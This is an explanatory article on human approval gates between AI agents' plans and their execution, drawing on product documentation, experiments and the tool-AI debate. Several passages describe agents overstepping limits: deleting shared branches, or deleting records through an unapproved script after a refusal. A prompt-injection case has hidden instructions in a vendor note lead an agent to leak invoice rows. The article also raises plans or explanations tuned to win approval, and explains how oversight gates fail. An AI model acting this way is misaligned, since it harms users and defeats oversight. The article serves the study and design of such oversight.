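# Human approval gates between AI-generated plans and their execution

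## What an approval gate is and where it sits in an AI agent

An approval gate is a point where the software around an AI system stops until a person accepts or rejects what the system has proposed. The proposal can be a written plan for a whole task or a single step, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Gates are common in products that let an AI model act on a computer. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 such products as of April 2026, and 15 of them let the user approve or reject individual operations while the system is working.

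### From answering to acting

If the manager of a small company asks a chatbot how to tidy up a customer database, the reply may contain a disastrous command, but the database doesn't change until somebody copies and runs the command, and that person can read it first. An *agent* is an AI model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and continues until a task is done. Because an agent runs commands itself, nobody has the chance to read them first unless somebody adds that step.

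Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a local error in a dialogue often remains text, while the same error in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. They study computer-use agents, which work through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Even one click by such an agent can be serious if it confirms a deletion. The same risk applies to agents that write code or call other programs directly.

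The model never accesses the database directly. It outputs text, some of which is a *tool call* that names a tool and gives the details of one concrete action for other software to perform. That software is the *harness*, the ordinary program around the model that carries out its actions and can block or pause them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word for the role of its coding agent, Claude Code, which supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. An approval gate sits in the harness, where a programmer can make the code wait for a keypress before it executes the model's request.

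### One task through the loop

The manager now gives an agent access to the customer database and the company's email account, and types "Clean up old customer records and email the summary." "Old" might mean no purchase for two years or for ten, "clean up" might mean deleting records, archiving them or merging duplicates, and the manager hasn't said who should receive the summary.

The harness sends this request to the model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a query that counts customers by the date of their last order. The harness checks the call against its stored settings. If the settings neither allow nor deny the call, the harness shows the manager a *permission prompt*, a message that lets a user allow or deny a tool call. Once the call is allowed, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, which uses the counts to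 choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic illustrates the cycle for developers with a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and in a fourth pass only reports that everything passes. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls. The cycle also continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. So if the manager denies a command that deletes 4,200 customers, the model may next propose a command that archives them or deletes them in a different way, and that proposal needs its own check.

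When a harness checks a tool call, the person usually comes last. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a call passes in order through hooks (small programs that a developer attaches to the loop), rules that deny calls, rules that force a question, the session's general permission mode, and *allow rules*, which are stored settings that let a class of tool calls run without a permission prompt. If none of these settles the call, it goes to a function that the developer can use to ask a person. A call approved at an earlier step never reaches that function.

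Suppose the developer of the manager's agent has put human approval for deletions in that last function, and a colleague later adds an allow rule for the whole database tool to stop prompts about harmless queries. Deletions now run without approval, though neither of them decided to remove the gate. A rule that requires a prompt before deletions would still have worked, because the harness applies such rules before allow rules. Broad allow rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one broad allow rule for shell commands. Many of those rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action.

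Other toolkits attach the gate to the tool. In an example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool that cancels customer orders as needing approval. When the model calls it, the harness doesn't cancel the order, but records a pending item and returns the run's saved state. The application approves or rejects the item, and the run resumes where it stopped. Since the developer can store that state, a reviewer can respond much later and doesn't have to be present when the model calls the tool.

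Writing "ask me before you delete anything" into the request is weaker than any of this, because the instruction is only text for the model and no code enforces it. When a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive.

### Where a person can decide

The manager's task could run as follows (the figures are invented).

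| Moment in the task | What the agent does or proposes | Possible gate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Queries that count customers by date of last order | An action gate, though an allow rule for read-only queries would usually skip it |
| Planning | A plan to delete the 4,200 customers with no order since 2021, then email the totals to the sales team | Plan gate |
| Deleting | The delete command itself | Action gate |
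| Emailing | The message, with its text and recipients | Action gate |
| Finishing | A closing report of what the agent did | None; the manager can only review |

A *plan gate* is a single approval gate on a written plan, before the agent carries out any of it. At this point the manager can see that the agent has taken "old" to mean no order since 2021, and can correct that in a sentence. Anthropic's Claude Code has such a gate, called plan mode. The model reads files and explores while edits are normally blocked. The user can then approve the plan and let the work run, approve it but review each edit, or send it back for changes. The second option adds action gates after the plan gate on the same task.

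An *action gate* is an approval gate placed on a single tool call just before it runs. The manager would see the actual delete command, including whatever condition the model wrote into it, and later the actual email. A plan that reads "remove inactive customers" cannot show whether the command does that. However, action gates can require many approvals. Wang and colleagues point out that a single coding request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of permission prompts. People who answer that many prompts tend to read them less closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

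Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, that resembles the manager's request. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An action gate on that command would have let the user catch any misunderstanding before the command ran.

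The manager can also review the result afterwards, but this is not a gate because the agent has already acted. The rows have gone from the database and the email is in forty inboxes, so a rejection can only start a repair. Repairs are sometimes easy. For example, Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can go back to an earlier state with a couple of keystrokes. But these copies cover only file changes, and Anthropic offers no equivalent for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. A backup might restore the deleted customer records, but the manager can't unsend the email.

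Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, a sample of nearly a million from outside developers' agents. Because one task may contain dozens of calls, the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher.

A late check is a gate if an action is still waiting for approval, and a review if nothing is. Programmers often have an agent submit its finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must merge before it enters the shared project. Reading the pull request before merging is a gate on the merge, but not on the commands the agent ran while it worked. The manager could get a similar effect by having the agent work on a copy of the database and leave the email in the drafts folder.

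Approval gates are easy to confuse with other controls. An interrupt button stops an agent that is already working, so it helps only if somebody is watching and reacts in time. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits what an action can reach once it runs, whether or not anyone approved it. A log records what the agent did and who allowed it, which helps with later review but cannot prevent an action. The terms can also be confusing, since OpenAI uses "interruption" for a pause that awaits approval, which is a gate.

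Sandboxes and gates are often used together. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one setting for what its coding agent, Codex, can technically do and another for when Codex must stop and ask. In the usual configuration, Codex freely edits files and runs commands inside the project folder, without network access, and asks permission when an action needs to go beyond those limits. The sandbox boundary therefore determines where the action gates fall.

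### From copying by hand to runs of several hours

Before agents, a programmer who wanted help from a language model pasted a question into a chat window and pasted the answer back. Code editors made this faster by suggesting the next few lines, which the programmer accepted with the Tab key. In both cases, the programmer performed the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls such a user an operator. As the agent does more on its own, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. The essay treats the choice among these roles as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action.

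In Cursor's code editor, tab-completion suggestions had 2.5 times as many users as agents did in March 2025. InfoQ (2026) reported that by April 2026, agents had twice as many users as tab completion.

Claude Code's early default was an action gate on every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), this meant users could not start a large task and walk away. In usage data Anthropic collected in late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions were already auto-approving every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step beforehand to watching and stepping in. Between October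 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default in Claude Code on its main subscription plans. A second model allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Some companies now leave agents running for hours. Anthropic describes research agents at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, that work overnight and have finished pull requests ready by morning. In a run like that, a person may not make any decision about the work until the merge. InfoQ reports that 35% of merged pull requests in Cursor's own engineering team came from agents working autonomously on remote servers.

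## How a human decision before action can reduce harm

People argued about the value of human approval long before agents had permission prompts. Part of that argument was whether a person can judge a proposal whose consequences they cannot foresee, and this question still matters for anyone who designs an approval gate.

### The exchange over "tool AI"

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that AI systems should propose actions and leave people to carry them out. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool such as Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change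 the settings.

Karnofsky described agents and tools as systems that both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well. Programmers can replace the "execute" step with a "summarise" step if they can separate the calculation from what follows, and he believed they could do this with nearly all modern software. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user, since neither step is an instruction to maximise anything.

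Karnofsky had sketched the program a year earlier in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The code predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. The user can then look at the predicted results, add constraints and ask again.

An approval gate lets a person stop an AI's plan before it is executed, much as a driver can decide not to follow a navigation system's directions. But the approver has less to do than the driver, who carries out the directions and will see the barrier at a closed bridge. A manager who approves a command to delete old customer records doesn't carry it out, and may see nothing more until the records are gone.

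Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky the same year and criticized the idea of basing the human decision on a summary. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree with billions of branches. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. They can still approve or reject the proposal, but they are then deciding whether to trust the system.

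Yudkowsky thinks that asking for an understandable explanation doesn't solve this, because somebody has to specify what makes an explanation good, and the system will search for whatever scores well. If explanations are scored on the accuracy of their predictions, the system could give a patient a grim forecast that comes true because the patient believes it and gives up. If they are scored only on good results, a false explanation can score higher than a true one whenever it leads the person to approve the plan that the system rates higher.

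Yudkowsky's objection is about a system far more capable than its reviewer, and many of today's proposals are much easier to judge. The manager knows whether the sales team should receive a customer summary and can check the recipients without foresight. A delete command is harder to judge because its effect depends on data the manager may not have looked at, and the protein is harder still. Gates are therefore still useful wherever the reviewer can check something that matters, but that range shrinks as people give agents work they couldn't do themselves.

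Karnofsky also expected people to keep the execution step for themselves, because connecting Google Maps to a car's controls would be neither easy nor tempting. Tallinn answered that a trivial "master" program could turn such a tool into an agent by acting on whatever it recommended. On this point Tallinn was closer to what happened, since in many products one setting now lets the harness run everything the model asks for. (There is also an economic objection, that agents will simply outcompete tools, which concerns whether people keep a gate rather than what it achieves.)

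Karnofsky later advocated work on AI risk. He had suspected that the tool-agent distinction explained why so few experts seemed worried, but in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he wrote that he no longer thought the experts had strong reasons of that kind for not worrying. His change of mind about the experts doesn't by itself show that the tool design would fail.

In his reply, Yudkowsky said he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but hadn't made much progress.

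### Three conditions for averting harm

In an ordinary harness, an approval gate can reduce harm only if the harm would come from an action the harness can hold back. A gate on tool calls cannot stop a reader from following bad medical advice. Tallinn worried that even the calculation inside a tool might have side effects, for example if the system seized computing resources to answer a hard question. A more everyday example is an agent that, while still exploring and before presenting any plan, runs a query so heavy that the company's database stops responding.

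Where the premise holds, a gate averts the harm from a dangerous action only if three things happen:

- The gate stops the action before it runs. Call the share of dangerous actions that it stops *g*.
- The reviewer recognises the danger and refuses. Call the share of stopped dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses *d*.
- The refusal holds in what the agent then executes. Call the share of refusals that hold *b*.

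The share of dangerous actions averted is then

averted share = *g* × *d* × *b*

Each factor covers only the cases that survived the step before, so the multiplication doesn't assume that the three are independent.

The gate often fails because the user has switched it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If dangerous actions are as common in those sessions as in others, *g* across all sessions cannot be above 0.75, even if the gate works perfectly in the rest.

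A reviewer can approve a dangerous action without reading the prompt, or after reading it carefully if it doesn't reveal the danger. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A reviewer who refuses everything also gets *d* = 1, so *d* means little without knowing how many harmless proposals get through.

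*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent ultimately executes. If a manager rightly refuses an agent's command to delete records, but the agent then deletes them through a maintenance script that needs no approval, the refusal has not prevented the harm.

An approved action can also change before it runs. If the manager approves a harmless script and something then rewrites it, no reviewer has seen the dangerous version, so the failure belongs in *g*. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient the reviewer saw, and checking again if any of them changes.

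The table follows 1,000 dangerous actions through two gates, with *g* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.95 in both.

| | *d* = 0.136 | *d* = 0.758 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the gate | 900 | 900 |
| Refused by the reviewer | 122 | 682 |
| Averted | 116 | 648 |
| Averted share | about 12% | about 65% |

The values of *g* and *b* are invented. Both values of *d* come from experiments described in later sections. The lower value, 0.136, comes from Anthropic's test of ordinary permission prompts, and the higher value, 0.758, comes from the best of four interfaces that Hossain and colleagues compared. The two experiments used different people and tasks, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to a better interface.

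Even a perfect reviewer would avert only 85.5% here, because some actions never reach the reviewer and some refused actions run anyway. With the weak reviewer, a gate that paused every dangerous action for review would raise the result from about 12% to about 13%. A team in that position would gain far more from better decisions than from more prompts. With the stronger reviewer, the same change adds about seven percentage points, which may well be worth the effort.

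More prompts can make things worse, because a tired reviewer refuses fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that safety is highest when only some actions are sent for review. This result comes from a model rather than a study of real reviewers. Suppose a gate stops 70% of dangerous actions (*g* = 0.7) and the reviewer refuses 30% of those (*d* = 0.3). With *b* = 0.95, the gate averts 20% of dangerous actions. If the designer raises *g* to 0.9 and the extra prompts lower *d* to 0.2, the share falls to 17%.

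The formula gives every dangerous action equal weight, however harmful it is. A gate that averts 65% of dangerous actions may avert far less than 65% of the damage, for instance if one of the actions it misses deletes the backups.

### Other benefits and costs

Much of a gate's everyday value comes from improving plans that aren't dangerous. The manager who corrects the meaning of "old" in a plan can save a day of rework, even if it prevents no disaster. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans were probably misunderstandings or matters of taste. Karnofsky liked a similar process in Google Maps, where the user sees a route, adds a constraint and gets another.

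A gate also slows the agent down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and that the problem grows with the number of agents. If an agent is using the wrong template and must ask before each batch of 100 emails, the first annoyed customer can reply before the other 4,100 emails go out. The delay helps even if the manager barely read the first prompt, but it nearly disappears if the manager clicks through all the prompts within a minute.

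Finally, the harness can record who made the decision and what they saw. If the wrong customer records are deleted, the company can find out whether the prompt was unclear, the manager misread it or the agent did something other than what the manager approved, which makes the next mistake easier to prevent. However, a record can also make a person responsible for something they had no real chance to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users now bear almost the entire burden of oversight but mostly lack the means to do it well.

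The most worrying drawback is misplaced confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked work that agents had done. Their success at finding defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed, so it was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. Organisations can make the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that oversight can stop working long before any particular failure gets through. During that time, the approval log looks the same as it would if everyone were paying attention.

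People may also take less care elsewhere because a gate exists. Suppose nightly backups would undo half of the damage an agent does, and a company drops them because a manager now approves every deletion. If the gate averts 12% of the damage, the company suffers 88% of it instead of 50%. These figures are invented, and the evidence that organisations make this trade is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues document a related loss of skill among reviewers, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has when it fails. People who mostly approve an agent's work gradually lose the ability to judge it, so *d* can fall over months even if the gate stays the same.

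### A harmful plan that looks good to an expert

Replacing a weak reviewer with a better one helps only so much, because a skilled reviewer can still miss a fault. Suppose a database engineer reviews a plan to move a company's customer records to a new system. The steps are in a sensible order, the plan includes a backup, and the tests pass. But one conversion rule strips the leading zeros from account numbers, so some customers will get other people's invoices. The engineer would understand the fault at once if someone pointed it out, but nothing in the plan draws attention to it.

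Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed in a similar way. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Expertise helps, but experts also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts). Experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

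The value of *d* in the formula therefore depends on which dangerous plans arrive. Suppose an expert refuses 90% of harmful plans with a visible flaw and 5% of harmful plans that look good. If four in five harmful plans have visible flaws, *d* is 0.73. If the agent improves until only one in five does, *d* falls to 0.22, even though the expert works just as hard. With the earlier values of *g* and *b*, the averted share drops from 62% to 19%. The better agent may still be safer overall, because it may propose fewer harmful plans, but the gate contributes less of that safety. A team that measured its reviewers against last year's agent could easily overestimate the share of harmful plans they now refuse.

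Training could push in the same direction. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if developers count approvals as success, a system might learn to produce fluent, confident plans that are easy to skim, because tired reviewers approve them. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to mislead anyone, but a tool could do so without anyone intending it if training rewards approval regardless of whether the plan is good. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't claim to have measured it in a deployed system.

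A reviewer who can't judge a plan by reading it may still be able to try part of it. The engineer could approve the move for 50 records and compare them with the originals, just as a laboratory would test the proposed protein before any patient received it. The reviewer can then judge visible results instead of having to predict them. Karnofsky wrote elsewhere in his essay that complex plans usually fail without feedback. But a small trial can miss problems. The 50 records might contain no account numbers with leading zeros, and some harms appear only at full scale or after months. If experts can't see a plan's fault and a small trial can't reveal it, human approval adds almost no protection.

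### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

Hossain and colleagues give an example of a different problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

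Everything on that permission prompt is in order, since the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is unremarkable. The only problem is where the agent got the file's contents several steps earlier. Even a rested, careful reviewer who sees only the prompt has good reason to approve it, so breaks or a second reviewer with the same prompt would hardly help.

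A plan gate at the start might not help either. The agent hadn't yet read the vendor's note, so its original plan could have been harmless and exactly what the user wanted. The reviewer would then have been right to accept it.

A reviewer who must approve every step of a task usually has fewer useful chances to stop a harm than there are steps. If a harm needs ten steps, any refusal ends it, and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the chances are rarely independent, because the same person looks at every step with the same mistaken idea of what the agent is doing. If the first nine steps looked normal, the tenth probably will too. A refusal also doesn't always end the task, since the agent may look for another way. In the invoice case, the reviewer has only two useful chances, when the agent copies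 the rows and when it sends the file, and many gates would let the copying through without review because it looks like ordinary work inside the project.

The reviewer needs to connect the action on the screen with what came before it and with what the user originally forbade. Showing the whole history helps, but doesn't guarantee that people will make the connection. Hossain and colleagues tested two interfaces that contained all the necessary facts, one as a log in time order and the other with the combined consequence written out. Participants knew that their job was to approve or deny requests, yet with each interface they approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in which the violation depended on a link across several steps, though these numbers are small.

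## Reviewing a whole plan before anything runs

A plan gate shows the reviewer all the intended steps together, an approach designers call plan-then-execute. When permission prompts appear one at a time, the reviewer has to remember how each one connects to the others. The weakness of a plan gate is that the reviewer approves only a description, which the agent still has to turn into actions.

### From request to approved plan

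For the manager's clean-up of customer records, the harness first lets the agent read the database but not change it. The agent investigates and writes a plan, then the harness waits for the manager, who can edit the plan, ask for another, reject it or accept it. The harness lets the agent delete records and send email only after the manager accepts a plan.

Claude Code's plan mode follows this order, with exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can run shell commands while it explores. Because these can do much more than read, an automatic check reviews them by default where it is available. Otherwise, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, neither safeguard applies to exploratory commands, apart from a few special cases. The model still has instructions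 to plan without editing, but the harness no longer blocks edits.

The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it before deciding whether to approve it. Approving the plan also determines how its execution is supervised. The option that lets the work run usually puts it under the automatic check, but if bypass is enabled, the same option turns off further prompts for the rest of the session. A user can therefore accept a sensible plan and, with the same keypress, remove the gates that might have caught a departure from it.

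*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. If the request is unclear, the agent asks a question before planning. It then shows a list of steps, each with a title, details and the specialised agent that will do the work. The user can edit the list or comment on it, and reviews each new version. Execution starts only when the user presses the accept button or types "accept". Mozannar and colleagues chose to have plans written in ordinary sentences because people understand these more easily than computer programs, although programs can express more.

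A plan gate is most useful when the user has information the agent lacks. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. The researchers also replaced the user with a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each of 162 test questions. The share of questions the system answered correctly rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. However, the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer when the agent had none, so plan review accounts for only part of the gain.

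People often discover what they want only when they see the first results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a tool for scientists in which planning and execution alternate. The agent proposes several plans in the researcher's document. The researcher picks one, edits it and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the whole plan, or run one step, correct its output and rewrite the steps that follow. The agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher.

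In a lab study, 16 researchers completed 86 steps with Cocoa and edited 28 of them. The system rewrote later steps 14 times after a change. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window with the same underlying agent (a median rating of 4 against 3 out of 5), and about as easy to use. Because the study compared Cocoa with chat, it can't show whether alternating works better than a single approval at the start. Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and strategic decisions. Keeping a step gives researchers more control than approving it, because the agent never performs it.

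Cocoa mostly searches and summarises scientific papers, so a researcher can run a step just to see what it returns. The manager can't experiment this way with a step that deletes 4,200 customer records.

### An experiment on editing plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans when they have the chance. It analysed results from 248 people recruited online, who worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. In a 2 × 2 design, about half of the participants could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to take it as it was. Within each half, some could check and correct every action during execution, while the others had the plan executed automatically. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people.

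The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so its error rates no longer describe current agents. The way people responded to its plans is more likely to still apply.

Three tasks came with a correct plan and three with a faulty one. He and colleagues graded each final plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered the whole request with all necessary details. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The last column of the table gives the share of participants who were right, meaning that they trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower.

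| Task | Original plan | Grade without editing | Grade after editing (two groups) | Judged the plan correctly (range over four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 11–27% |
| Pay off a credit card | Faulty | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 80–97% |
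| Book flights | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 75–85% |

On average, editing lowered the grade slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. It helped only with the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The software could run only one action per step, so it would have left one transaction out. Even there, only 10% and 13% of participants in the two editing groups got a correct result, although nobody in the other groups did.

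Editing damaged all three good plans. In the alarm task, the two groups that couldn't edit the plan got correct outcomes 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the two groups that could. The strict format may explain some of this, because each main step had to contain exactly one action with all its details. A participant who tidied up the text could break a plan that still made sense to a human reader. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times. Such edits would probably do less harm with an agent that interprets plans more flexibly.

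The trust answers are more worrying for gate designers. Among participants who couldn't edit, 81% to 97% trusted the correct plans, depending on the task and group, and 79% to 97% trusted the faulty ones, so their trust was almost no guide to which plans were faulty. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were plausible because they had a clear structure and covered most of each request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

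The participants were handling somebody else's errands, and the only money they had at stake was a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The manager knows the company's customers and would probably do better. The faults were also ordinary mistakes rather than dangers, and participants said whether they trusted a plan instead of approving or rejecting it. Still, people in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with faulty plans as riskier, and most participants still didn't spot the faults.

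Even with a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 tasks ended in a wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in almost as many it failed to produce a valid action. A current model would fail less often, but it still has to turn the plan into actions after approval.

In the Japan trip task, for example, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose a suggested itinerary that conflicted with the request. With automatic execution, 3% to 6% of the outcomes were correct, compared with 22% to 23% when participants could check each action. He and colleagues conclude that involving users during execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning, although the benefit was statistically clear only in this task.

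### What a 39% rejection rate can mean

In real work, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, since people who approved out of habit would be unlikely to reject so many plans.

But Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections, and many may have nothing to do with safety. In Claude Code, the option for declining a plan is "No, keep planning", which a user would also choose if they wanted a shorter plan or a different software library. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, the 12 users often edited plans, usually to add subjective preferences. Users also normally turn plan mode on themselves, perhaps because they already expect to have comments on the plan.

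A plan also gives the user more to object to than a single permission prompt does. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real plans vary in length and objections aren't independent, but the gap could arise this way even if users gave each step no more thought than they give a permission prompt.

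The most likely explanation is that people do read plans, mainly to see whether the agent is about to do what they want. They would notice that the agent has misunderstood "old", but could easily miss a conversion rule that strips zeros from account numbers. So 39% is not an estimate of *d*, the share of dangerous proposals that a reviewer refuses. To estimate *d* for plans, a team would have to insert plans with known dangers into ordinary sessions and count the refusals. Anthropic did this with single commands but reports no such test for plans.

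### Developers who supervise through the plan

Two field studies published in 2026 found that experienced developers did much of their supervision during planning. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and split large tasks into small ones. Some wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show the agent what they meant. They hoped this early effort would save them reviewing and repairing later.

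The developers rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. They did review the results, but several judged the finished code largely by the plan. One developer looked at the plan, objected if something was wrong and otherwise said, "I don't care what it does in between." Treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" saves a lot of reading. But if the agent departs from the plan, nobody is watching when it happens, and reviewers later start by assuming that the agent followed it.

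Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers working on their own projects in coding sessions of about 40 minutes, and analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. They compared what they saw with Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots. In that account, the operator makes a plan and then separately translates it into commands. With a coding agent, the written plan is usually also the instruction, so if a reviewer approves a plan with a gap, the agent will have to fill the gap somehow.

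Developers therefore revised their plans repeatedly. Some had the agent interview them about missing details, and others had a second model criticise the plan until both models agreed. Several then felt able to let the agent run unattended, and one Reddit user described agents that ran "for days without interruption".

Neither study measured whether this planning prevents harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks, where a departure from the plan is less likely to compound. Park and colleagues selected the threads with the most material about supervision, which probably over-represents people who think about it a lot. They leave future experiments to test whether more planning reduces later correction.

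### How the work departs from an approved plan

When a plan is vague, the agent makes decisions that the reviewer may think are already settled. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." He wanted a route planner with a setting for how long a traveller stops on the way, but an agent that has only been told about a stop at one particular place may build just that stop into the code. Similarly, a plan to "remove inactive customers" leaves the agent to decide what to do about a customer who hasn't ordered for years but still owes money.

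Longer plans don't necessarily solve this. Five of the 12 participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study complained that plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. A participant in He and colleagues' experiment called the plans "far, far too detailed". A plan needs detail about choices that affect what happens to the data, and can be brief about the rest.

Even a precise plan can rest on a false assumption. Suppose the agent begins deleting and finds that 310 of the 4,200 customers have unpaid invoices. In He and colleagues' experiment, a participant who noticed during execution that the plan lacked a step could no longer add it. Magentic-UI is more flexible because its lead agent repeatedly assesses progress, and if it decides that the plan needs changing, it returns to planning and asks the user to approve the new version. On a set of difficult browser tasks, tested without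 a user, the system replanned in 52.9% of cases. But the user gets to decide only if the model recognises that it needs a new plan, so an agent that considers unpaid invoices irrelevant will carry on deleting.

In Claude Code, approving a plan ends plan mode, and the user has to re-enter it to plan again. Anthropic says that if the user approved the plan with the automatic check switched on, the model is also nudged to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The check should block actions that go beyond the request, but it may not catch a doubtful decision within the request, such as whether a customer with an unpaid invoice counts as "old".

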